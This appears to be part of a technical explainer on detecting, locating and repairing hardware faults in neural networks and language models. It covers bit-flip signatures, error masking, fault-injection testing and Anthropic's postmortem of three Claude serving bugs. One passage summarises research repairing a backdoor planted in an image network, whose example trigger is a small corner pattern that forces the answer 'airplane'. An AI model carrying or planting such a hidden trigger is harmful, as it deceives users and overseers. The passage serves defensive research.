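In a Hamming code, the syndrome of a flipped bit is a column of $H$. Here the signature is an unknown multiple of a column of $J$, so the columns must differ in direction, not just in length. The same requirement applies to the coefficients of the real-number checks on weights.

They also have to differ by more than the noise, which comes from rounding if the two runs do their arithmetic in a different order. Let $L$ be the length of the signature (the square root of the sum of its squared entries) and $\varphi$ the angle between the signatures of two weights. Software that picks the closest direction is certain to choose correctly between them only if the noise is shorter than

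$$L\,\sin(\varphi/2).$$

The signatures of $w_1$ and $v$ are 41° apart, so a signature about three times as long as the noise is enough to tell which one is faulty. If two signatures are only 1° apart, the signature has to be about 115 times as long as the noise. A fault can therefore be easy to detect but hard to locate, as with checksums.

The formula for $\Delta y$ also fails for large changes. Flipping the sign bit of $w_1$ turns it into −1, and the formula predicts changes of −6, 0 and −6. But the neuron's sum for the first input is now negative, so its output is zero and the actual changes are −3, 0 and −6. $w_1$ is still the closest match in this small example, but in a deep network one large error can switch many neurons on or off, and the match may be much worse. An operator could simulate every possible flip, but the 6.91-billion-weight model from the opening section has about 111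 billion of them, and testing one per second would take about 3,500 years.

### Faults that no test can separate

Some faults have identical signatures on every possible input. Consider a neuron with a single input, $f(x)=v\cdot\max(0,wx)$, where $w$ is positive. Doubling $w$ gives

$$v\cdot\max(0,2wx)=2v\cdot\max(0,wx),$$

which is also the result of doubling $v$. The two faulty networks compute the same function, so no choice of test inputs can show which weight changed.

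A neuron in a real network has many incoming weights, and doubling one of them is not the same as doubling $v$. But a single fault can double them all. In int8, a neuron's incoming weights may share a floating-point scale factor, and flipping the lowest exponent bit of that factor doubles or halves them all. For a ReLU neuron without a bias (a constant added to the sum), this has the same effect as a processor defect that doubles or halves the neuron's output. In many current language models, each neuron multiplies two sums together after passing only one of them through a nonlinear function. Doubling all the weights in the other sum also doubles the neuron's output.

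Measuring values inside the network can resolve the ambiguity. In the single-input example, the value between the two weights doubles if $w$ has doubled and stays the same if $v$ has doubled.

Two faults can also produce the same outputs as a different single fault. In the two-input example, suppose $w_1$ changes from 1 to 2 and $w_2$ from 2 to 4. The outputs become 6, 12 and 18, exactly as if $v$ had doubled from 3 to 6. An investigator who assumes a single fault will blame $v$ and halve it to 1.5. This changes a healthy weight and leaves three weights wrong instead of two, much as a Hamming decoder does when it mistakes two flipped bits for one. Here, however, the change restores the correct output for every input. The network works again, but an engineer looking for the bad memory cells will look in the wrong place.

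Finally, a fault may have no signature. If every test input makes the neuron's sum negative, the neuron always outputs zero, and small changes to $w_1$, $w_2$ or $v$ don't affect the network's output. The test set has to include inputs that activate the neuron.

### Choosing test inputs for CLIP

Fault tests on CLIP, a network that matches images with captions, depend heavily on the choice of inputs and on what the software compares. CLIP can classify an image by giving a probability to each of several captions, such as "a photo of a frog". To choose test images, software can flip random bits in the weights, one at a time, and note which images' probabilities change. It then keeps the few images whose probabilities change most often.

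In simulations, ten images chosen this way detected more than 95% of new single-bit flips when the software compared all the probabilities with stored values. The detection rate was below 20% when the software checked only which caption had the highest probability, because most flips change the probabilities slightly without changing which caption ranks first. Running ten test images for every 10,000 ordinary ones adds 0.1% to the computation.

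These images show that a weight has changed but don't identify it. A parity bit in the lowest bit of each weight, as in weight nulling, can identify the weight. The software then flips each of that weight's 16 bits in turn and reruns a test image until the original probabilities return. Because parity can find the weight among millions, the network's behaviour only has to distinguish 16 possibilities. In the simulations, which covered only one flip at a time, this repaired every flip that the test images had detected.

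### How language models mask faults

Engineers say an error is masked when it shrinks or disappears on its way to the output. Huang and colleagues measured this masking in the bit-flip experiments mentioned earlier, using a tool called LLMFI. They tested Microsoft's Phi, DeepSeek and Google's Gemma on 13 tasks in reasoning, languages, mathematics and programming. In each trial they flipped one bit in a computed value or a weight while the model was reading the prompt, producing the first token of its answer, or producing a later token.

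Here are the average scores of the three models on four of the tasks:

| | ARC (science questions) | BoolQ (yes or no) | GSM8K (mathematics) | HumanEval (programming) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fault | 76.3% | 83.7% | 61.2% | 42.4% |
| Wrong value, first token | 73.4% | 79.5% | 60.0% | 38.5% |
| Wrong weight, first token | 75.8% | 83.1% | 59.0% | 37.4% |
| Wrong value, later token | 76.2% | 83.7% | 60.5% | 42.0% |
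| Wrong weight, later token | 76.3% | 83.7% | 60.2% | 41.9% |

Across all 13 tasks, the average score never fell by more than about five points. Part of this resilience comes from the tests. ARC and BoolQ are multiple-choice, and the first token determines the answer, so a later flip is very unlikely to change the score. On XCOPA, a test in less common languages, the models did little better than guessing even without faults, so a flip could not lower their accuracy much. A test set for finding faults should therefore contain tasks that the model does well, and the software should compare the model's numerical scores as well as its answers.

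Huang and colleagues also tested the same kind of flip in each block of the model in turn. In Phi, flips in any of the first 29 blocks gave an ARC score between 81.26% and 82.21%, while flips in the last three gave 80.16% to 80.39%. They conclude that later blocks correct many of the errors made by earlier ones, and that errors in the last blocks reach the output because little computation remains to correct them. The scores support a modest version of this conclusion. Phi scored 85.20% without faults, so a flip in an early block already lowered the score by three to four points, and moving it to the end lowered it by only one or two more. The score is little help in locating a fault among the first 29 blocks, because flips there gave results within one point of each other.

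Within the last block, the weakest part was the down projection, the matrix that compresses the wide middle of the feed-forward step back to the model's normal width. Flips in its results reduced BoolQ scores from between 82% and 85% to 76.78% for Phi, 72.13% for DeepSeek and 74.58% for Gemma. The matrix that widens the data was the most resilient. Huang and colleagues explain that widening spreads an error over more numbers, while compressing concentrates it. The order of the steps may matter just as much, because an error after the widening step still passes through the rest of the feed-forward step, while an error after the down projection goes directly into the block's output.

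Depth poorly predicted the effect of some other faults. While writing, a language model stores intermediate results for all earlier tokens in the KV cache. Flipping bits there lowered the score by less than one point on average, but in Phi the score was 82.50% when the flip was in layer 8 and 73.33% when it was in layer 9. The effect of a fault also depended on when it occurred. In one mathematics problem, Huang and colleagues injected 100 faults at every fourth token. Faults at most positions hardly affected the answer, but at two positions accuracy fell by up to ten points. The researchers suspect that such tokens contain a number or a step that the rest of the solution depends on.

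A larger version of Phi with 41.9 billion weights divides many of them among "experts" and uses only some experts for each token. On ARC and BoolQ, only 20% to 30% of the experts were active. When a weight was wrong while the model processed the prompt, the larger model's ARC score fell by 0.7 points, compared with 1.4 for the smaller Phi. A fault in an unused expert does no harm and has no signature, like a fault in the neuron whose sum is always negative. The router that chooses the experts is much more sensitive to faults, but it contains less than 0.1% of the weights.

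Two flips in the same weight did somewhat more damage than one. Phi's average over all 13 tasks was 61.92% with two and 63.97% with one.

Before a fault occurs, an operator can use these results to decide where to put checks. Huang and colleagues applied checksums only to matrices that compress the data or keep its width, such as the down projection. This covered about 31% of the matrix arithmetic and prevented 80% to 90% of the accuracy loss. They also generated the first token twice and compared the two results, which caught 82% of harmful faults and increased waiting time by 3.4%. The comparison missed some faults that had already corrupted the stored context, because both attempts started from the same wrong values.

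### Layers that compensate for one another

Later layers can also hide a fault by changing what they do. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, removed attention layers from a language model and found that another layer often made up for part of the loss. This happened even in models trained without dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training and so might be expected to teach it to cope with missing parts. They also found late feed-forward layers that lower the score of the model's most likely next token. If an earlier fault reduces that score, these layers may lower it less than usual, which would hide part of the fault.

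The compensation is incomplete. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) removed single attention heads, the units that make up an attention layer, and found that the amount of repair varied widely between prompts. Later parts of the network sometimes overcompensated. A head's signature can therefore be strong on one test input, weak on another and reversed on a third.

Layers also oppose one another when nothing is missing. Each layer of a language model adds its output to a running total called the residual stream. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, compared the directions of these additions over about 100,000 tokens. In five of seven model families, a layer tended to undo part of what the layer before it had added. Neighbouring layers' additions typically had a cosine similarity between −0.15 and −0.3, on a scale where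 1 means the same direction, 0 means unrelated directions and −1 means opposite directions. If both additions have the same length, a score of −0.3 means that the second cancels 30% of the first. Unrelated random additions of this size (4,096 numbers) would almost never score below −0.1.

The pattern was absent early in training and grew stronger over time. Patrawala and colleagues suggest that layers add candidate features and the next layer removes the unsuitable ones. When they changed the strength of a layer's addition, the next layer's correction changed to match. The next layer might therefore partly cancel a hardware error that resembled an ordinary addition. However, they did not test hardware errors, and they also found directions that the next layer reinforces.

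This mechanism probably doesn't explain the flat scores that Huang and colleagues measured in Phi, because Phi is one of the two model families in which Patrawala and colleagues found no such corrections. Something else must mask errors there, perhaps that a small change in the answers' scores often leaves the best answer in first place.

Signatures computed by running the whole network include any compensation by other layers. Judging layers one at a time can mislead. A layer may still be important even if removing it changes little, because other layers can compensate for its loss. A healthy layer that is compensating for a fault may also behave so unusually that it looks faulty. When a clean copy of the network is available, the first layer whose values differ from the copy's is a better suspect than the layer whose values differ most.

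### Does a neuron have one job?

Locating a fault from symptoms would be easier if each neuron had one recognisable job. If a model started handling dates badly, an investigator could start with the date neurons. Researchers have generally thought that this rarely works, because networks mix unrelated concepts in the same neuron.

Nick Cammarata of Goodfire, a company that studies the internals of networks, disputed this in October 2026 in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. Cammarata estimates that about 90% of the neurons in one open language model have a single main job, if a neuron's positive and negative outputs count as separate jobs. In November 2026, Anthropic researchers reported in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* that a neuron seldom contributes two unrelated concepts at the same time. This is a weaker claim than Cammarata's, since a neuron could handle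 dates in one text and brackets in another without ever handling both at once.

There is also evidence, though weak, that concepts can be spread over several dimensions. Cognitive Revolution's *Thinking in Silico*, a podcast summary of an interview with Goodfire's Dan Balsam, gives the example of an image network that represents a rabbit in a few dimensions, with the ears in one place and the face in another. The two views are partly compatible. The summary describes the feed-forward layers, where the neurons are, as fairly sparse and already tractable, and recommends the multi-dimensional approach for the residual stream, which collects the output of every layer.

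Even if every neuron had only one function, many neurons could share the same function. Their faults would then have similar signatures, so the network's behaviour would narrow the fault only to a group of neurons. Specialisation also makes faults easier to miss. A flipped weight in a neuron that responds only to Finnish grammar would have little effect on the results of an English test set. A damaged super weight is much easier to detect because it affects the network's output on almost any text.

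### True locations and learned defects

The true location of a flipped bit is the address where the memory differs from the original file, and anyone with the file can check it. A bad multiplier also has a true location, although finding it may mean running the same calculation on other hardware. When training itself produces bad behaviour, the defect is in the original file, and there may be no earlier, correct value for any weight. Most research on "fault localisation" in neural networks concerns training defects, so its success rates do not apply to hardware faults.

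Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2025), in *Fault Localisation and Repair for DL Systems*, tested five tools on 22 mistakes in the design or training of neural networks, such as choosing the wrong learning rate or leaving out an activation function. They inserted 13 of the mistakes and took the other nine from questions on the programming site Stack Overflow. Four of the tools follow rules or monitor training. The fifth was GPT-4, an OpenAI language model from 2023, which read the program and listed possible causes.

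At first a tool scored only if it named the known mistake. The researchers then searched for other changes that would repair the network equally well. They altered one setting at a time, retrained the network ten times for each version, and continued from the best versions. On average they found 69 alternative repairs for each inserted mistake and 28 for each real one, although for four of the 22 they found none. Accepting these alternatives changed the share of causes that each tool found (its recall):

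| Tool | Only the known repair counts | Alternatives count too |
|---|---|---|
| DeepDiagnosis | 15% | 20% |
| UMLAUT | 21% | 25% |
| Neuralint | 22% | 39% |
| DeepFD | 31% | 61% |
| GPT-4 | 84% | 91% |

DeepFD's score doubled without any change to the tool. GPT-4 found far more than the others, but it gave six or seven suggestions per program, and even counting the alternatives, only 46% of the causes it named were correct. Its training data may also have included the Stack Overflow questions, but that cannot be the main reason for its lead, because it did better on the mistakes the researchers had inserted.

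A single failure here had dozens of acceptable repairs, whereas a Hamming code assigns one repair to each syndrome. A developer could fix the failure at the change that caused it or elsewhere.

### Does repairing the suspects prove the diagnosis?

A learned defect has no known location to compare a diagnosis with, so researchers often test the diagnosis by repairing the suspected part. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2026) did this in *Shapley-Guided Neural Repair Approach via Derivative-Free Optimization* with a tool called SHARPEN. One of their targets was the backdoor, a hidden behaviour that somebody trains into a network. For example, a small pattern in the corner of any picture might make the network answer "airplane". SHARPEN estimates how much each neuron contributes to the wrong answer, ranks the layers and then the neurons, and searches for new weights for the highest-ranked neurons.

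To test the ranking, Sun and colleagues ran the same search on random neurons and on those at the bottom of the list. The table gives the reduction in each problem:

| Neurons repaired | Backdoor | Deliberately misleading images | Unequal treatment by race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest-ranked | 99.1% | 95.0% | 90.8% |
| Random | 0.5% | 0.5% | 36.4% |
| Lowest-ranked | 0.05% | 0.7% | 16.7% |

The ranking clearly found neurons where a repair could work. For the first two problems, repairing almost any other neurons failed, but repairing random neurons removed more than a third of the unequal treatment. The backdoor diagnosis compared the faulty network with a clean version from before the attack, which the researchers had because they planted the backdoor. An operator who had a clean version could simply go back to it. The attack consisted of ten further rounds of training, which can change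 weights throughout a network, so it may have altered other neurons besides the highest-ranked ones.

Other methods compare failures with successes and need no clean version. Nakagawa, Tokumoto and colleagues (2025), in *An Experience Report on Regression-Free Repair of Deep Neural Network Model*, worked on a Fujitsu network that sorts pictures of cars into seven classes. They selected weights that strongly affected the misclassified pictures, excluding any that also strongly affected correctly classified ones. They then adjusted the selected weights, trying 66 combinations of settings with ten runs each. When they allowed no new mistakes on either the training or the test pictures, the repair typically fixed one picture or none. The selected weights evidently also helped the network classify other pictures correctly.

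For some defects, the location is a matter of definition. *FairFLRep* (Openja, Arcaini and colleagues, 2025) treats unfair behaviour as the fault and assigns it to the weights that contribute most to it. This is a sensible way to choose which weights to adjust, but there is no independent fact about which weights are at fault, so nobody can measure how often the method finds the right ones.

Research on editing facts gives a further reason to doubt that a successful repair proves where a fault was. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Peter Hase and colleagues, 2023) tested whether finding where a model stores a fact helps to change it. The study located facts with causal tracing, which scrambles the model's representation of a subject, such as the Eiffel Tower, so that the model no longer answers "Paris" when asked where it is. The method then restores the original values at one layer and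 measures how much of the answer returns. When the researchers edited the weights of different layers to change the model's answer, the tracing results were of almost no use in predicting which layer would work best. Edits often succeeded in layers where tracing had found little.

Later work supports both sides. In *Mechanistic Unlearning* (2024), Guo and colleagues reported that it helps to target the layers that look up a fact, which they identified through a more detailed analysis of the mechanism. Their edits held up better when they asked for the fact in a different format, and were harder to undo with further training. Zihao Wang and Victor Veitch were more sceptical in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (2025). They found that optimised edits at randomly chosen places in a model could work as well as adjusting the whole model. A successful edit at a suspected location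 is therefore weak evidence unless edits elsewhere fail, which is why Sun and colleagues' comparison with random neurons is valuable.

The same caution applies to hardware. In the two-input example, halving a healthy $v$ made up for faults in $w_1$ and $w_2$. A repair that restores the right outputs shows that the network works again, but you can only tell which weights were wrong by comparing them with the original file.

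### Three faults in Claude at once

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, published in September 2025, describes what happens when several faults overlap in a working service. In August 2025, users of the company's Claude models began to complain about poor answers. The weights were not to blame. Engineers eventually found three separate faults in the systems that run the models:

| Fault | Models affected | Symptom |
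|---|---|---|
| Some requests went to servers set up for much longer texts | Sonnet 4 | generally worse answers |
| A wrong setting on some servers with Google's TPU chips | Opus 4.1, Opus 4, Sonnet 4 | stray Thai or Chinese characters, obvious errors in code |
| A compiler bug in the step that picks the next token | Haiku 3.5, possibly Sonnet 4 and Opus 3 | the most likely token sometimes missing from the choices |

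The first fault began on 5 August and affected about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. The other two followed updates on 25 and 26 August. On 29 August, a routine load-balancing change sent many more requests to the wrong servers, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, the first fault affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests. Follow-up messages usually went to the same server as the first, so some users had repeated trouble while others noticed nothing.

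A complaint about Sonnet 4 in the last days of August could have come from any of the three faults. Their rates also differed by platform. On Amazon's service, misrouting never affected more than 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests, and the other two faults did not occur. Anthropic reports that the mixture looked like random, inconsistent degradation and did not point to any single cause, so an investigator who expected one fault would have been looking for a pattern that didn't exist.

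The faults were harder to find because their effects were masked. The company's regular evaluations missed the problem, partly because Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes. One fault had also been hidden by a workaround that engineers added in December 2024, when they noticed that the most likely token sometimes disappeared. In August they fixed what they believed to be the cause and removed the workaround, which exposed a deeper bug in the same step. Whether that bug appeared depended on which operations ran before or after it, and even on whether debugging tools were switched on. The same prompt could work once and fail the next time.

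Signatures still helped when they were distinctive. Thai characters in an English answer are hard to explain as normal variation, and Anthropic has since added a test for unexpected characters to its release process. For the compiler bug, engineers wrote a short program that reproduced the error on TPUs and gave correct results on ordinary processors, so they could study the error without the language model. They could not reproduce the bug on Sonnet 4, but they reversed the update there anyway, since doing so didn't require knowing which part had failed.

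## Testing a localisation scheme before relying on it

Before rewriting a weight or withdrawing a GPU, an operator needs to know how often the scheme identifies the right one. Fault injection can measure this. A tester deliberately corrupts a chosen component, records which one it was, and compares that record with the scheme's report.

### Sorting the results

| Outcome of a trial | What it means for the operator |
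|---|---|
| Right component named | The repair or replacement works |
| Wrong component named | A healthy part gets changed and the fault remains |
| Fault detected, no location | The operator has to recompute or reload more than necessary |
| Fault missed | The wrong value stays in use |
| False alarm on a healthy run | Wasted work, or damage if the scheme repairs automatically |

The tester has to decide in advance what counts as a correct localisation. If the component in the fault model is a GPU lane, the scheme has to identify the lane, not just one of its 128 wrong results.

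Crashes need a separate count because they alert the operator without the scheme's help. Chai, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Analysis of LLM Vulnerability to GPU Soft Errors*, flipped bits in a GPU's registers, which hold the numbers an instruction is working on, while the GPU ran six small language models. With one flip per run, 21.7% of runs crashed or gave a different output. With eight flips, the figure rose to 85.6% and crashes became the main problem.

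The other 78.3% of single flips left the output unchanged, but the tester should not discard all of these trials. If a flip hits a number that no later instruction uses, there is nothing to find. But a flipped weight that doesn't affect one prompt is still in memory, and a scheme that overlooks it has missed a fault. The tester should therefore record separately whether the fault changed any value the checks cover and whether it changed the output.

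### Why accuracy is not enough

The protected network's score on test questions is a poor measure of whether the scheme works. In Huang and colleagues' experiments, single flips lowered average scores by at most about five points, so a scheme that did nothing would have come within about five points of the fault-free score.

Suppose the lowest bit of an int8 weight flips. One scheme restores it, a second misses it, and a third changes a correct weight by one step. The network will probably give the same test answers in all three cases, so the schemes get equal scores, even though the third leaves two weights wrong instead of one. The damage may only appear on other prompts or after many such repairs.

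Recording accuracy alongside the five counts is still useful because it shows which missed faults matter. If a missed fault causes a large drop in accuracy, the fault model's minimum fault size is too large.

### Which faults to inject

| Run | What to inject |
|---|---|
| Single faults | Every size in the fault model, at many positions |
| Pairs in one protected group | Equal, opposite and unrelated errors |
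| Clusters | The patterns that shared circuits produce |
| Faults in the checks | Wrong check bits and checksums |
| Persistent faults | One defect, over many inputs |
| Healthy runs | Nothing |

The tester should report results for single faults separately by fault size. A scheme that located every exponent-bit flip in a bfloat16 weight but no other flips would score 50% if the tester chose bits at random, and 100% if the tester chose only exponent bits.

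Software can test a memory code without sampling because the syndrome depends only on the error. In a 72-bit word, it can try all 72 single flips, 2,556 pairs and 59,640 triples. Checks on rounded numbers need repeated trials because their behaviour also depends on the data.

Testing with random pairs of errors can miss the worst case. For example, a scheme might check a block of 32 results using a plain sum and a position-weighted sum. If two results are wrong by the same amount, the ratio of the residuals is the midpoint of their positions. That midpoint is a whole number for 240 of the 496 possible pairs, so the scheme identifies a correct result as faulty for 48% of such pairs.

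If the two errors have unrelated sizes, the ratio is rarely a whole number, but the software must allow some tolerance for rounding. If it accepts any ratio within 0.1 of a whole number, it will still report a single position for about a fifth of the error pairs whose ratio falls inside the block.

A faulty check can cause healthy data to be "repaired". Guan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Strix*, protect the memory of a neural-network chip with row and column checksums. If only the row check or only the column check fails, their design treats the checksum as faulty and leaves the data unchanged. This is sensible for single faults, but a pair of data errors can trigger the same rule, which only a test with pairs would reveal. For example, if two entries in one row are wrong by 5 and −5, the row sum is still correct and two column checks fail, so the rule would treat two correct checksums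 as faulty.

Simulated persistent faults should cause errors intermittently, as real ones can. Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SDCs in the Wild*, replayed the workloads that had exposed defective GPUs at ByteDance. Some GPUs gave a wrong result every time, and others as rarely as once in 100 million replays.

In *Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale*, Lei, Zheng and colleagues (2026), also at ByteDance, traced one GPU's errors to a matrix multiplication that went wrong only when its inputs lay in certain ranges. Where the correct value was $-8.58\times10^{20}$, the GPU sometimes returned a number near zero, a large number with the wrong sign, or infinity. A tester can imitate this by varying the inputs, the size of the error and how often it occurs.

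Healthy runs must use the same type of processor, number format and network as the finished service, since all three affect rounding. Khosla's bfloat16 threshold, for example, would need recalibrating for a real model on other hardware.

### Where to inject them

The easiest way to test a scheme is to change a number in the program that runs the network. This imitates a flipped bit in a weight well, but it imitates a defective processor less well, because the circuit's layout determines which numbers go wrong.

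*ENFOR-SA* (Tonetto, Traiola and colleagues, 2026) compared software fault injection with a simulation of a chip's registers at every clock cycle. The chip multiplies matrices on an 8 × 8 grid of cells that pass numbers to their neighbours. Across ten image classifiers, a bit flip changed the network's top answer in 2.98% of software trials but only 0.55% of hardware simulations, because many faults in the circuit disappear before they reach a value accessible to software. No single factor would correct for this difference, because the gap was 1.6-fold for one network and 11-fold for another.

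For localisation, the pattern of errors a fault produces matters more than how often the fault does harm. In the same chip, one wrong control bit can corrupt the result in its own cell and in every cell below it, so a fault in the third row of the grid can spoil six results in one column. If each row of results has its own pair of checksums, each affected row contains only one error, and the scheme can locate all six. If each column has its own pair, all six errors fall under the same pair and the scheme can't separate them. A tester who injected one wrong value at a time would rate these two arrangements equally.

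Software injection can also make faults look too mild. *Evaluating Different Fault Injection Abstractions on the Assessment of DNN SW Hardening* (Esposito, Guerrero-Balaguera and colleagues, 2024) compared flipped weights with bits permanently stuck in a GPU's registers and arithmetic units. At most about 10% of the flipped weights changed the network's predictions, compared with up to 31% of the stuck bits. Up to 47.5% of the stuck register bits caused a crash, compared with none of the flipped weights.

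The better of two protection methods also depended on the kind of fault. Both methods limit how large activations can become. These are the accuracies of MobileNetV2, a small image classifier, at comparable error rates:

| Protection | Wrong weights | Stuck arithmetic unit |
|---|---|---|
| None | 66.6% | 34.3% |
| Swap ReLU6 | 81.6% | 60.6% |
| Ranger | 69.4% | 68.5% |

The two studies got opposite results partly because the faults they tested last for different lengths of time. Tonetto and colleagues injected momentary bit flips, which often vanished, while a stuck bit can corrupt many calculations. Neither study measured localisation, so a success rate from software trials could be too high or too low.

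Hardware data can make software injection more realistic. *Thales* (2022), for example, uses a chip's design to estimate how likely a fault is to reach each value in the software. These estimates matched the results of circuit-level injection, which for one small layer covered every register bit at every clock cycle, about 2.6 billion trials.

Tung and colleagues propose a similar method for GPUs with permanent defects. The tester divides a layer's results into chunks that match the circuit's repeating pattern, then inserts zeros, infinities and flipped bits in the proportions measured for that circuit. The tester should probably replace some of the zeros with leftover numbers, like those found on a busy GPU.

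Even then, some faults are easy to overlook. When Chai and colleagues traced 200 silent corruptions, 11% came from wrong addresses. In one case, the GPU wrote a correct value to the wrong place. This can cause two errors at once, leaving an old value where the result belonged and a misplaced one elsewhere. A test that only flips bits in results will never create that combination.

Defective hardware provides the most realistic test. Checksums regularly raised alarms on only one of the faulty nodes that Ma and colleagues tested, which a good score on injected faults would not have predicted. An operator who takes a faulty GPU out of service should keep it for testing.

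### How many trials are enough

Suppose a scheme names no wrong component in 3,000 independent trials. If its true rate of wrong locations were $p$, the chance of such a clean result would be $(1-p)^{3000}$. Setting this to 5% gives

$$p=1-0.05^{1/3000}\approx0.001.$$

If 3,000 trials produce no failures, the tester can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 0.1%. In general, $n$ trials without a failure give an upper limit of about $3/n$. Running a network with one damaged weight on 3,000 prompts does not count as 3,000 trials, because it tests only one fault.

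The limit holds only for the kind of fault in the trials. Suppose 99% of the faults on some hardware are single and 1% are pairs of equal errors in a block of 32 results. The scheme marks a healthy result as faulty for 48% of those pairs, so about 0.5% of all faults lead to a wrong location, five times the limit from the single-fault trials. Each kind of fault needs its own trials, and the tester should weight the results by how common each kind is on the real hardware.

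An operator who plans automatic repairs also needs to know what share of the named locations are wrong. If the scheme names a component in only 500 of the 3,000 trials and is right every time, the upper limit on that share is 3/500, or 0.6%.

False alarms add up quickly because a network runs so many checks. A typical language model with 32 layers has seven matrix products to check in each, four in attention and three in the feed-forward step. That makes 224 per forward pass, or run through the network. With a false-alarm rate of $10^{-6}$ per product, the chance of at least one false alarm in a pass is

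$$1-(1-10^{-6})^{224}\approx0.000224,$$

or about one in 4,460. At 20 passes a second, the operator would see a false alarm roughly every four minutes.

The tester can measure this false-alarm rate directly. If three million healthy products produce no alarm, the rate is below $10^{-6}$ with 95% confidence. This takes about 13,400 passes, or 11 minutes at the same speed. The passes should process as many tokens at once as the real service does, because each extra row in a product adds another chance of a false alarm.

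Real faults are much rarer. Lei and colleagues found 18 cases of silent corruption in 35 million GPU-hours of training, about one per 1.9 million hours. A GPU with a false alarm every four minutes would produce about 30 million of them for each real case. Their system surely missed some faults, and training differs from answering users, but neither comes close to making up a difference that large. At this false-alarm rate, an alarm justifies repeating the calculation but doesn't justify changing anything.

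### What to do after an alarm

Repeating one product out of 224 adds less than 1% to a typical forward pass. If the software fixes the order of operations, the operator can compare results exactly and narrow down the cause in three steps:

1. **Repeat the product on the same processor.** If the result changes and now passes the check, use the new result and log the processor. A momentary fault will have disappeared.
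2. **If the alarm returns, compare the stored weights with a clean copy.** A hash is enough for this. If the weights differ, reload them and repeat the product.
3. **If the weights match, run the product on another processor.** If the result changes and passes the check, move the work there and withdraw the original processor for testing. If both processors agree to the last bit, the likely cause is rounding, although a software bug that affects both is also possible.

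Lei and colleagues' system, Aegis, uses a similar approach. During training, it runs checks that need little computation, including checksums that use the GPU's more precise internal sums. When a check flags a possible error, Aegis repeats the calculation while the GPU would otherwise be idle and compares the results bit by bit. This slowed training on about 10,000 GPUs by 0.86%. After deployment, other methods found only one case that Aegis had not.

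A fault that disappears on repetition may still be permanent. The 18 cases studied all came from lasting defects in 13 GPUs, yet none of the defects caused an error every time. One GPU affected only one of 50 identical training runs of a small model. If a GPU fails in 2% of runs, a 95% chance of seeing a failure requires about 150 runs. If it fails in one run in 100 million, that rises to about 300 million runs. Keeping a log of confirmed errors is more practical than repeating runs. Momentary faults are unlikely to strike the same GPU repeatedly in a large fleet, so repeated errors on one GPU suggest a lasting defect.

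Standard hardware tests can't show that a suspect GPU is free of defects either. Zheng and colleagues report that synthetic tests missed more than 60% of defective GPUs, while Lei and colleagues report that offline diagnostics missed about 30%. Different tests and samples may explain the gap. Zheng and colleagues instead run the same training data through two groups of machines and compare the results between stages of the model. They remove the group with the faulty stage, restart training within an hour, and look for the defective GPU afterwards. Only a quarter of their defects appeared before the GPUs entered service, and 40% appeared after about a year, so operators need to keep testing older GPUs.

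Repairing a value in place is reasonable when tests have shown that miscorrection is rare, as with a code protecting memory in which nearly all faults are single bit flips. It may also be the only option on a device with no clean copy of the weights or no time to repeat a calculation. Otherwise it saves little and risks damaging healthy values. If 0.5% of repairs are wrong, 1,000 repairs will damage about five healthy values and leave the original faults in place. The scheme's own checks may still pass, so operators should compare the hash of each repaired block with the hash of the original.
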